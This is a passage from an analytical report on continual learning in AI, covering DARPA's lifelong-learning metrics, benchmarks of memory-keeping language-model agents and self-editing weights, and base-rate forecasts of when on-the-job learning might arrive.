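Baker and colleagues attribute the gap to the usual trade-off between stability and plasticity. The clearest example in their results is Pennsylvania's object-recognition experiments. A method that learned how to learn new objects quickly had a sample efficiency of 3.40, compared with 1.61 for the factorized method. But it lost 20.8 points on old tasks, while the factorized method lost only 0.4. The team chose to develop the factorized method because it forgot less.

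HRL tested the trade-off directly by changing one setting. Its agent protected important weights with a relative of elastic weight consolidation. HRL cut the strength of this protection to a tenth of its normal value and ran 15 dispersed lifetimes, matched with 15 at full strength:

| Strength of protection | PM | FT | BT | RP | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −2.73 | 9.96 | 1.15 | 1.57 | 7.07 |
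| One-tenth of normal | 0.26 | 9.52 | 1.27 | 2.07 | 3.23 |

With weaker protection, the agent retained its old skills better and its performance relative to its experts rose by about 30%, but its sample efficiency fell by half. A simple view of the trade-off predicts the opposite, that weaker protection makes an agent learn faster and forget more. The changes in relative performance and sample efficiency were statistically significant. The improvement in retaining old skills narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and forward transfer barely changed.

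HRL had predicted that strong protection would hurt performance in dispersed lifetimes, where blocks are short and the agent often stops practicing a task while it is still bad at it. Strong protection then preserves the poorly learned behavior and interferes with learning when the task returns. HRL suggested that the amount of protection should depend on how well the agent has learned the task.

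There was a trade-off between speed on one side and retention and overall performance on the other. Across all the program's runs, performance maintenance and forward transfer were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. Maintenance and sample efficiency had a weak negative correlation of −0.25. Designers therefore can't rely on accepting some forgetting to improve learning, or on accepting worse learning to reduce forgetting.

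### What the tests left out

The lifetimes were short, with HRL and SRI each using three tasks with two variants each and no other team using a longer list. New and colleagues attribute this to the amount of computation required. Six task versions are too few to reveal the loss of plasticity that Dohare and Sutton's group later found over thousands of tasks. New and colleagues had proposed a measure that might have detected it, called cumulative gain, but the program never used it in an evaluation. The measure gives each learning block +1 if performance rose during the block, −1 if it fell and 0 if it stayed flat, then averages the results.

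Every lifetime ran in a simulator, on tasks the researchers had chosen. Rivera, Ashcraft and colleagues (2022) argue in *Latent Properties of Lifelong Learning Systems* that existing metrics mix up an algorithm's quality with the structure of the tasks. SRI, for example, expected strong forward transfer even from an ordinary learner, because most of its scenarios were battles with similar rewards. Ted Senator's program office could use the scores to see whether a team was improving on its own tasks, but not to learn how the team's system would do on someone else's.

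Performance maintenance measures changes in skill, so a system that never learned anything has no skill to lose and could get a perfect score of zero. The published averages include every run, whether or not the system learned its tasks. Baker and colleagues recommend that future tests first set a minimum level of performance that counts as having learned.

The program did not formally measure how much computation the systems used, and let each team judge its own. Using early versions of the systems, the laboratory roughly compared how long a lifelong learner and a single-task expert took per attempt at a task. The lifelong learners took 1.27 to 2.53 times as long. That is manageable, but it is an average over a short lifetime and doesn't show whether the computation per task would keep rising as tasks were added. Some newer tests of AI agents report cost alongside performance, as in a talk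 published by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026).

The program also tried and abandoned a sixth metric, performance recovery. A lifelong learner should get better at recovering when an old task returns in a changed form. The testers counted how many attempts the system needed to regain its earlier score after each change, fitted a line through these counts, and used the negative of its slope as the metric. A system that took 400 attempts after the first change, 300 after the second and 200 after the third would score +100.

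Some systems never regained their earlier scores, and noisy results made it hard to tell when the others had. The metric measured a change in an already uncertain quantity, which compounded the errors. A more robust statistical test would have needed too much computation. New and colleagues concluded that the metric had "high variability and limited utility", and Baker and colleagues hoped to redesign it.

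De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) found in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* that several leading methods forget a lot when they start a new task and then recover, a pattern they call the stability gap. DARPA's tests evaluated systems only after each learning block, so they would have missed any drop in performance that recovered before the block ended. Users would notice these drops, because the system would do old tasks badly for a while each time it started learning a new one.

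### The five questions

By the program's definition, the systems learned after deployment, since they improved through their own practice and no engineer retrained them between tasks. But deployment meant the start of a simulated lifetime, and the testers had fixed its sequence of tasks in advance. No system had a user, and none had to keep working while it learned.

The systems kept old skills imperfectly, but much better than McCloskey and Cohen's network had. Average losses were no more than 9 points on the 101-point scale for every configuration except two of Pennsylvania's search robots and its fast-learning recognition method. A robot that loses a few points on each skill and relearns them when the skill comes up again could still be useful. But the tests were too short to show whether such losses level off or keep growing.

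There is good evidence that old skills made new ones easier for HRL's agent and for Argonne's in Roundworld, both of which did far better than specialists with the same practice. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Forward transfer was usually positive, but its size means little, and Pennsylvania's final search robot and SRI's alternating learner both did worse than specialists. Thrun found roughly the same thing with photographs in the 1990s, that earlier learning helps most when the tasks are closely related. The DARPA tests used harder problems and included some check on forgetting.

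The program did not establish whether any of these systems could keep learning for a long time with bounded memory and computation. Two of its five metrics were meant to address this, but both measure how quickly a system learns a handful of tasks. None of the five measures memory use, and none of the tests ran long enough to reveal growth in memory or computation.

The five systems do not seem to have continued learning after their last evaluations, but researchers have kept using the metrics. *L2Explorer* (2022), which describes the simulator Argonne used, adopts all five metrics. Newer tests for language-model agents, such as the one in *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025), still measure forward and backward transfer.

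## Learning in large language models and their agents, 2020–2026

NELL's researchers wanted a program that would read the web and understand it a little better every day. Large language models read far better than NELL, but they learned to do so in one huge training run before release. That run gives a model much broader knowledge than the four million or so well-supported beliefs that NELL collected in eight years, and the model avoids errors such as NELL's classification of browser cookies as baked goods. Its learning stops when training ends, however. If a company changes its chief executive the following week, the model won't have that information unless someone includes it in the input.

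Thrun's aim of learning from a few examples became feasible in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 could learn many new tasks from a handful of examples in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. To sort customer emails, for example, a user can paste in three labeled "refund" or "delivery" and add an unlabeled fourth, which a current model will usually label correctly.

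A language model's training text helps it learn new tasks, much as pictures of a bottle, a hammer and other objects helped Thrun's learner with the shoe, but on a vastly larger scale. Thrun's learner also kept every picture, so each new object could help with the next. But a language model loses the examples a user gives it when the session ends, so it needs as many for the tenth batch of emails as for the first.

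*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test of agents that act step by step in an environment, comes close to Thrun's original setup. An agent completes two basic tasks of two actions each, then attempts a related task that needs four. The testers compare it with an agent that goes straight to the harder task, to separate what the first agent learned from practice from what it already knew.

### Where experience goes

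A deployed model works inside a harness, the software that assembles its input, carries out its actions and saves its files. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes learning by the whole system with a single formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for everything saved outside them, $e$ for the latest experience and $U$ for the update procedure. In a frozen model $\theta$ never changes, so anything the system learns must be stored in $s$.

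| Where the experience goes | How long it lasts | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The context window, the text a model can take in at once | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits | No |
| A shortened summary of a long session (compaction) | As long as the session, with details lost | No |
| Notes, rules and skill files | Until the model or a person edits them | No |
| A searchable store of past cases (retrieval) | As long as the store exists | No |
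| The developer's next training run | Until the developer replaces the model | Yes, but engineers do it |
| Test-time training | Depends on whether the system keeps the change | Usually |
| Self-rewriting | As long as the edited copy is in use | Yes |

Suppose a clinic uses an agent as its receptionist, and the agent books a new patient for a Friday with a doctor who doesn't see new patients on Fridays. After the complaint, the agent saves a note about this, and the harness adds the note to the model's input the next time someone calls. The model has not changed, but the system no longer makes the mistake. If the notes outgrow the context window, the harness searches them and supplies only those that look relevant.

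*CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, was an early agent of this kind. It worked in ScienceWorld, a simulated world with tasks such as growing a plant, and updated a written memory after its attempts. When it repeated a task, it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learned from its own written comments, by 23 points. Its saved memory raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in a new environment and by 13 on a new task. Further memory updates added 17 points in the new environment and 7 on the new task. The first-attempt gains are forward transfer without any change to the weights, though within a single simulated world.

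Ordinary products now include such memory. *Continual Learning Exam* describes the memory and skill workflows in Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, where the developer sets rules for how the system saves and reuses experience, and the agent has some choice over what to keep. These are the best-documented examples from late 2026 of deployed systems that retain what they learn from their work, which they store as text and files. Updating a model's weights from a user's own work still seems to happen mainly in research.

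Saved experience can also do harm. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 12 rounds of repairs in which the same families of bug kept returning. An agent with a separate memory for each family scored 0.063 higher on average than one with a single shared memory, and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. The agent with shared memory therefore scored 0.008 lower than the one that never updated, because advice that suited one kind of bug interfered with repairs of others. Separate memories help only if the system can tell which family a new task belongs to. Elastic weight consolidation similarly did well in van de Ven and Tolias's tests when task labels identified the task.

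*SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of harness and memory on ten models and found that an added memory system did not reliably beat the one built into the harness. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to use the memory it already had was more successful. The model then read 6.8 times fewer lines of files, and its pass rate on a standard set of software repairs rose by 16.7 points. Its accuracy also rose by up to 11.8 points on unseen questions from *MetaClaw* (2026), a simulation of 44 workdays in which users' feedback keeps changing the rules. These gains came from a developer's training run rather than from learning on the job, but the training improved how well the model could learn from later work.

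Developers can also include records of past use when they train a new model. This changes the weights, but only on the developer's schedule, and it mostly teaches the new model what many users have in common. The new model is unlikely to learn the clinic's rule about Fridays, and the clinic would probably not want it to.

### Changing the weights from use

In November 2026 a team led by Jiajun Fan published a method called self-rewriting, in which a model edits its own weights. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, describes the main experiment, on an open model with 27 billion weights:

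1. The researchers gave the model its own weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems, and the ability to run itself.
2. The model compared answers it had finished with answers that had hit the length limit. It found a direction in its internal activity, meaning a particular combination of many units, that distinguished the two.
3. It weakened that direction in its weights, without any ordinary training.
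4. The edited model answered 490 new problems, in a test the researchers had fixed in advance. Its accuracy was 6.6 points higher, or about 32 more correct answers.

A common way to make an edit like step 3 is to replace a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W - \alpha\, d\, d^{\top} W$$

where $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = 1$ the matrix can no longer write anything in that direction. The rest of its output stays the same, so an edit of this kind can be much more selective than ordinary training.

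A second, independent editing session also improved the model significantly. In a commentary with the same title as the paper, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) reports that the researchers also gave the model a damaged version to repair, and that larger models did better after the repair. Downes thinks the paper could come to be seen as a major turning point.

The gain is impressive for an edit the model found itself, and it lasts because the edit changed the weights. But the edit fixed a habit of running out of space, which had hindered the model on mathematics it could already do. Learning a new job also requires learning things the model doesn't know. The model also had graded answers to learn from, while feedback in most jobs comes later, is vaguer and is sometimes wrong.

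Test-time training is an older and more general approach. The system builds a small learning problem from the material it meets during use, such as predicting the next words of a document, and adjusts its weights or a separate adaptive memory to do better at it. As *Continual Learning Exam* notes, this contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps the useful changes for later sessions. Test-time training also brings back the problem of forgetting. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites work in which a language model forgot a great deal as it adapted to one thing after another, but forgot less when it replayed examples it had generated itself.

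Researchers have mostly tested these methods on whether a model learns a new fact or improves on a task with its own training and test sets. It is still unclear whether changing the weights works better than keeping notes over a long run of related work. When it was published, the most careful benchmark so far had been used to test only notes and other saved text.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system gets better at a job by doing it. The team, from Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Snorkel AI, required that a capable model start each task well below the maximum score, that the problems in the task's stream share some hidden structure, and that earlier problems reveal something useful about later ones. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and learnable.

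The last column below counts how many of the 12 tested systems did better, on average, with their experience than without it.

| Task stream | Problems | What there is to learn | Systems that experience helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including ones that are silent for now | 12 |
| Database questions | 40 | What the cryptic table and column names mean, and what changes halfway through | 12 |
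| Furniture sales | 12 | How demand grows in three cities when only one store's figures are visible each year | 12 |
| Software repair | 19 | How two real Python projects are laid out and tested | 8 |
| Poker | 120 | The betting habits of three kinds of opponent | 7 |
| Disease studies | 20 | What determines survival in a fictional disease, across five studies that measure different things | 5 |

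A strong model can earn a high score without learning anything, so the benchmark runs every system twice. In one run it carries its experience forward, and in the other it meets each problem fresh. The difference is the gain, which the team divides by the room for improvement:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

On the database questions, a correct answer scores higher the fewer trial queries the system needed, and a wrong answer scores zero. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with its experience and 0.205 without it. The maximum is 1, so its gain was $0.346 / 0.795$, or about 44% of the possible improvement.

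This is a better measure than DARPA's forward transfer ratio, which could be very large for a system that started near zero. But even an ideal learner would fall short of 100%. A perfect score on the database task requires answering every question without a trial query, including the first, when the system knows nothing about the database. The scores below therefore somewhat understate the systems' performance. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page mentions work on human baselines for some of the tasks, which would give a fairer standard.

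The table gives average gains across the six streams, from the June 2026 paper and from Snorkel AI's leaderboard in late November.

| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain, paper | Gain, leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
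| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad the model edits itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 15.5% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 8.1% | $13 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
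| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15 |

Every system learned something on average, but none captured much more than a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues emphasize that the simplest approach, keeping the whole history in the model's context, beat software designed to manage memory. A full-history system did take first place, and the approach beat the expensive ACE. But on the same model, Mem0 matched full history at the same price in the paper and scored higher on the leaderboard. The margins of error run from about 3 to 9 points, and one system's gain doubled between the paper and the leaderboard, so only the large differences are meaningful.

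General ability did not predict how much a system learned. Among Anthropic's models with full history, Sonnet gained more than Opus, and Google's Flash gained far more than its Pro model, although Opus and Pro cost more to run. The results are also becoming dated, because in late November the benchmark still listed only the original 12 systems, while Snorkel AI ranks much newer models on its other benchmarks.

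### How the systems fail

In 16 of the 72 combinations of system and task stream, experience made the average result worse, though many of these declines were small. The clearest decline was in poker. Over 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the game's unit of stake) when it played each hand fresh, but only 115 when it used its notepad. Its opponents followed fixed rules that it could have exploited, but its notes about them reduced its winnings by almost two-thirds.

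The systems did best when the lesson was a fact they could store, such as that a channel exists or that a price column is in cents, and worst when they had to work out a general rule from partial and misleading evidence. In the fifteenth of 20 disease studies, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the groups. Earlier studies had covered them, but the agent decided that the definitions did not apply, gave all 28 groups the same three numbers, and scored almost nothing.

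Another common failure was overreacting to the latest result. One agent decided that it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed in New York and predicted about 230 a year for the next five years. When its next score was slightly lower, it decided that it had forecast too few and predicted growth from 321 to 580. Sales were in fact growing steadily, and the agent could have estimated that growth from all the years together. Asawa and colleagues also found systems that held on to early mistakes despite feedback.

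The team split each gain into the part from the first problem after conditions change, when a system has only older experience to use, and the part from the problems that follow. Agents given their full history, and Claude Code, adapted quickly within a set of conditions. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most from one set to the next but adapted less well to new information. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, carried over almost nothing. The trade-off between stability and plasticity therefore appears in systems whose weights never change.

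### Streams with something to reuse

The order and choice of tasks matter as much as the memory design. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of task stream for coding, research and language problems. In the controlled streams, later tasks are designed to reuse earlier solutions, evidence or ways of working. For example, one task might be to write a function that reads dates, and a later task to write a program that needs one. The naive streams don't guarantee any overlap between tasks.

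Shu and colleagues ran several memory designs on both kinds of stream, including their own, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable experience. The controlled streams showed differences in how well the designs took in new experience much more clearly than the naive streams, which hardly separated good designs from bad ones. On naive streams and on tasks held back from the stream, gains were often small, and memory sometimes lowered the score. A memory system that shows no benefit on an arbitrary list of tasks may therefore have had nothing to learn, and one that does well on a controlled stream may do little in a job whose tasks have less in common. DARPA's StarCraft tests had this second weakness, since most of the scenarios were similar battles.

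*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) used five streams of 100 linked tasks and let agents write and revise their own skill files. The files helped agents adapt, but the agents struggled to turn experience into skills that transferred. Less capable models tended to accumulate many narrow, fragmented skills. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to machine learning research, where each task is a whole cycle of forming hypotheses, running code and choosing a solution on a fixed budget.

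*Continual Learning Exam* is the closest of these tests to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 job roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, or levels, that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, passed 33.2% of the levels.

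The locked levels make these figures look worse than the underlying ability. An agent with a constant chance $p$ of passing each level would on average pass

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}$$

of all the levels. With $p = 0.75$ this comes to 46%, and the agent would finish 24% of the ladders, which is very close to what Opus 5 did. So its results look like those of a worker who gets each assignment right about three times in four, whether it comes first or last. If later assignments are harder, a steady rate could conceal some learning. The scores alone can't show it, because a stronger model passes more levels with or without experience.

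The paper also reports that feedback after a failed attempt, with one chance to revise, raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 points. This gain mostly reflects correcting the same piece of work rather than doing better on the next one.

Epoch AI, a research group, also tests newer models by giving each one eight practice runs through a game and then scoring two more. The published score is the better of the two, so it reflects general skill as well as learning. Epoch AI compares these results with runs designed to remove the effect of learning, but it has kept that comparison internal since September 2026.

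### The five questions

Agents that save notes learn after deployment. DARPA's simulated systems did not show this, since none of them had users. But the agents improve only modestly, making a quarter of the possible gain over a few dozen problems, which is far less than a new employee learns in six months.

A frozen model keeps the skills in its weights, but what an agent learns while working is easier to lose or corrupt. Compaction loses details, new notes can mislead, and advice from one kind of task can hurt performance on another. These problems are at least visible, since a person can open a bad note and delete it.

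Almost everything that makes these models quick to learn a new task comes from their original training. There is less evidence that work on one task speeds up the next. In *CLIN*, experience from earlier tasks raised the agent's starting score on new ones by 13 points, a good result but in a small simulated world. The gains in *AGENTCL* depended heavily on tasks designed to overlap.

Nobody has shown that the learning can continue for long with bounded computation. The longest stream in Continual Learning Bench had 120 hands of poker. If the system rereads its whole history for every problem, the total reading grows as fast as the computation needed to retrain on all old data. For 40 problems of one unit each, that is 820 units of reading instead of 40. Providers charge less for text they have already processed, and compaction caps the total but loses detail. Retrieval keeps the reading short,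 but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes how a growing store brings irrelevant results and contaminated notes.

The survival of these products is less of a concern than NELL's was, because paying customers support them and the companies don't depend on a single grant. Written notes can also outlast changes to a model's weights, because a replacement model can read the notes but doesn't inherit the changes.

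### Reached or bypassed?

The argument that the old goal has been reached rests on what users get. A system that remembers a clinic's rules, avoids last month's mistakes and handles an unfamiliar form after seeing two examples does most of what DARPA wanted from its office assistant. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that an agent can learn through its memory, taking in feedback, refining strategies and resolving contradictions between old and new knowledge, while the underlying model stays intact. On this view, it makes no difference to the clinic whether a rule is stored in the model's weights or in a file.

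Two papers support the view that the goal of lifelong learning has been bypassed. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* argues that a frozen model reasoning over temporary text is not a continual learner, because nothing in the system as a whole is lastingly revised, though it accepts that external memory can preserve information. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo* goes further and compares most agent memory to a note on a desk. It argues that brains store events quickly in one system and slowly turn them into general knowledge in another, while current agents have only the fast system. It also proves that an agent whose memory only retrieves past items can't apply an abstract rule to a situation unlike anything it has stored.

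The proof applies less strongly to notes that already state a rule, because the model can apply the rule to cases nobody has written down. A note that prices are in cents, for example, helps with any later question about prices. But a person or a system has to find the rule first, and the systems in Continual Learning Bench failed at this step in the disease studies and in poker. SRI's StarCraft learner had a sleep phase for finding such rules, though it also lost some of its old skills.

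The second reading fits the evidence better. Developers gave models knowledge and the ability to adapt quickly by training them on nearly everything in advance. This made learning on the job less necessary for many kinds of work but did not improve it much. Even *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, which favors the memory approach, says that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments. Saved notes may already be enough for a job that mainly involves local facts and fixed rules. But no deployed language model has been shown to build new skills out of old ones indefinitely, as Ring's agent was supposed to do.

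## What the record implies for forecasts

Anyone forecasting when AI systems will learn on the job can start with the attempts of the past three decades. For each of seven programs, the table lists what its leaders or funders promised, any deadline they set, and how the program ended.

| Program | Promise | Deadline | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrun and Mitchell's robots, 1992–1996 | Robots and software assistants that improve over their whole lives | None | The researchers moved on |
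| Ring's CHILD, 1994 | An agent that keeps building new skills from old ones | None | Never left its simulated mazes |
| CALO, 2003–2008 | An office assistant that adapts without reprogramming | A test every year | Ran its five years; Siri's founders and an Army tool came out of it |
| RADAR, 2003–2008 | An assistant for people overwhelmed by email | Beat a human assistant by the fourth year | Did so in the third year; the Navy adopted one of its methods |
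| NELL, 2010–2018 | A program that reads the web, and reads better each day | Every day | Probably stopped about a year after its main contract |
| Cogitai, 2015–2019 | Machines that learn continually from the real world and share what they learn | Sony products within three years of 2016 | Sold a decision service to businesses; two of its leaders moved to Sony AI |
| Lifelong Learning Machines, 2017–2022 | A "new computing paradigm" for machines that learn on the fly | None beyond the program's length | Left algorithms and a set of measures |

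Only four of the seven had anything like a deadline, and outsiders can check three of them, because CALO's scores are not public. RADAR beat its target by a year. NELL added facts daily, as planned, but its accuracy rose unevenly and sometimes fell. Sony seems to have missed its date, because by 2019 Cogitai had a tool for businesses rather than the smarter everyday objects in the announcement.

One success, one mixed result and one apparent failure can't show whether the field's forecasts run early or late, especially since the programs mostly gave no dates. The success was also the narrowest of the three promises, with a score and a comparison group.

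The programs' results are easier to compare. This table applies the five questions to each, with today's language-model agents in the last row.

| System | Learns after deployment | Keeps old skills | Learns faster because of them | Keeps going at bounded cost | Outlasted its funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrun and Mitchell's robots | For minutes, in a laboratory | Not tested | Yes, on closely related tasks | Not tested | Ideas only |
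| CHILD | In simulation | Not tested | Yes, on similar mazes | Not tested | Ideas only |
| CALO | In trials; scores unpublished | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Spin-offs |
| RADAR | In simulated use | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | One method |
| NELL | Yes | Mostly | Indirect evidence | Eight years, ever more slowly | Briefly |
| Cogitai | By its founder's account | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No |
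| Lifelong Learning Machines | In simulation | Partly | Partly | Not tested | Measures only |
| Language-model agents | Yes, in saved notes | Partly | Weak evidence | Not shown | Customers pay for them |

No row in the table has a clear yes in every column. Most of the gaps come from missing tests rather than failed ones, especially for resource use over a long life. The record is therefore a count of attempts that fell short of the full goal, with very few forecasts that anyone could score.

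### How earlier AI forecasts did

Forecasts of human-level AI provide a larger sample. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. It reduced each dated prediction to one year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Forecasts often differed by fifty years, so many had to be wrong.

The forecasts did cluster around 20 years ahead, however. Of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date about 20 years off makes a forecaster's work sound relevant and usually arrives too late to harm the forecaster's reputation. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them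 from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts did no better than anyone else, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how people had reached a forecast, such as by "expert authority", rather than whether they were experts. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several AI researchers were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

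Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the forecaster's field:

| Forecaster | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The clustering remains in every group but the last. The groups also differ a lot, and the people closest to the work are the most optimistic. Their optimism could reflect knowledge, but people who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it. The same doubt applies to the forecasts of today's laboratory heads.

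AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* reports that older and newer forecasts have fairly similar distributions, apart from the very oldest. This is weak evidence that forecasters learned little from what happened in between.

Armstrong and Sotala also reviewed research on when expert judgment is reliable. Experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and on problems they can break into parts. Forecasting human-level AI has almost none of these features. Learning on the job is somewhat better suited to forecasting, because researchers can test its parts separately and new benchmark results arrive every few months. As with human-level AI, a serious difficulty is that nobody knows whether it requires a known kind of work, whose duration people predict fairly well, or a new idea, whose arrival they predict badly.

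### A base rate from the failures

Laplace's rule of succession turns a count of failures into a probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow, asked by someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After $n$ failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is

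$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

This is the fraction of successes an observer would have seen after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record.

Suppose the count starts in 1995, when Thrun and Mitchell published *Lifelong Robot Learning*, and treats every year since as a failure. After 31 failures, the chance of success next year is 1/33, or 3%. The chance that each of the next five years also fails is

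$$\frac{32}{33}\times\frac{33}{34}\times\frac{34}{35}\times\frac{35}{36}\times\frac{36}{37}=\frac{32}{37}$$

so the chance of at least one success by the end of 2031 is 5/37, about 14%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, did the same calculation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Given the 64 years without AGI since the field's founding workshop in 1956, the calculation gave a 20% chance that it would arrive in the following 16 years. Davidson then explained why this estimate is unreliable.

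The rule's main problem is its starting point, a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Thrun, applying it to lifelong learning in 1995, would have calculated a 91% chance of success within ten years. Thirty-one failures have reduced the effect of this absurdly optimistic start, but it still inflates the 14% estimate.

Davidson's remedy is to choose a sensible chance for the first trial. If it is $1/N$, and the forecaster otherwise updates as Laplace did, the chance of success in the next $k$ trials after $n$ failures is

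$$\frac{k}{N+n+k-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case $N=2$. The formula gives even odds of success within the first $N-1$ trials, so the forecaster only has to decide how long the goal looked likely to take at the start. Someone who in 1995 would have given even odds of success within 30 years should set $N=31$, which gives a 5/66, or 8%, chance of success in the next five years.

Past projects help a little with this choice. Davidson lists 11 major scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years to complete. Assuming even odds of success within 75 years would cut the five-year figure to 5%. But the list leaves out projects that failed, and curing a disease is not obviously similar to getting a program to remember how its user likes reports written.

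The other big choice is what to count as a trial, which Laplace's rule doesn't specify. A calendar year is convenient, but a year in which three people work on a problem is a much weaker attempt than one in which a thousand do. A forecaster could instead divide all the research effort since 1995 into 31 equal portions and treat each as a trial. If the next five years hold as much effort as that whole period, they contain 31 more trials, and the estimate rises to 31/63, or 49%.

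Effort probably has diminishing returns, though, since the second thousand researchers partly repeat the work of the first. Davidson therefore counts percentage increases in total effort. Suppose, for illustration, that total effort has doubled ten times since the start. If it doubles once more by the end of 2031, that counts as a single trial, and Laplace's rule gives 1/12, or 8%. This calculation uses the same spending forecast as the 49% case and differs only in the unit used to count trials.

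| Assumption | Calculation | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, one trial a year since 1995 | 5/37 | 14% |
| One trial a month since 1995 | 60/433 | 14% |
| One trial a year since GPT-3 in 2020 | 5/12 | 42% |
| One trial per program, seven so far and five to come | 5/13 | 38% |
| Trials measured by effort, as much to come as in all the past | 31/63 | 49% |
| One trial per doubling of effort, ten so far and one to come | 1/12 | 8% |
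| Even odds in 1995 of success within 30 years, one trial a year | 5/66 | 8% |
| The same odds, with trials measured by effort | 31/92 | 34% |
| Even odds in 2020 of success within 30 years, one trial a year | 5/41 | 12% |

After so many failures, counting trials in months instead of years barely changes the estimate, but counting them by effort multiplies it by three or four. Davidson found a similar spread for AGI. With sensible first-trial odds, the central estimate of AGI by 2036 was 4% when trials were calendar years, 8% when they were based on researchers' work and 15% when they were based on computing power.

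The start date affects the forecast much less when the first-trial odds are sensible. Starting in 2020 instead of 1995 triples the forecast probability under Laplace's rule, but only raises it from 8% to 12% under a prior that gives even odds of success within the first 30 years. This matches Davidson's findings.

Excluding the rows that use Laplace's first-trial odds, the base rate for the next five years is between about 5% and about a third. The effort clock seems closer to how research works, which favors the upper half of that range. But the calculation ignores how close anyone is to the goal. In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made near-term forecasts of AGI too high, because systems were so far from the goal. Systems are now much more capable, so it could make the forecast too low.

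### Dated forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Several prominent people have put dates on learning on the job, or on a broader goal that includes it.

| Forecaster | When | What would count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | An AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human | Even odds by 2032 |
| A contributor to the scenario *AI 2027* | 2025 | The same | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
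| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that could do an employee's or intern's work | About a decade |
| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after a first partial version |
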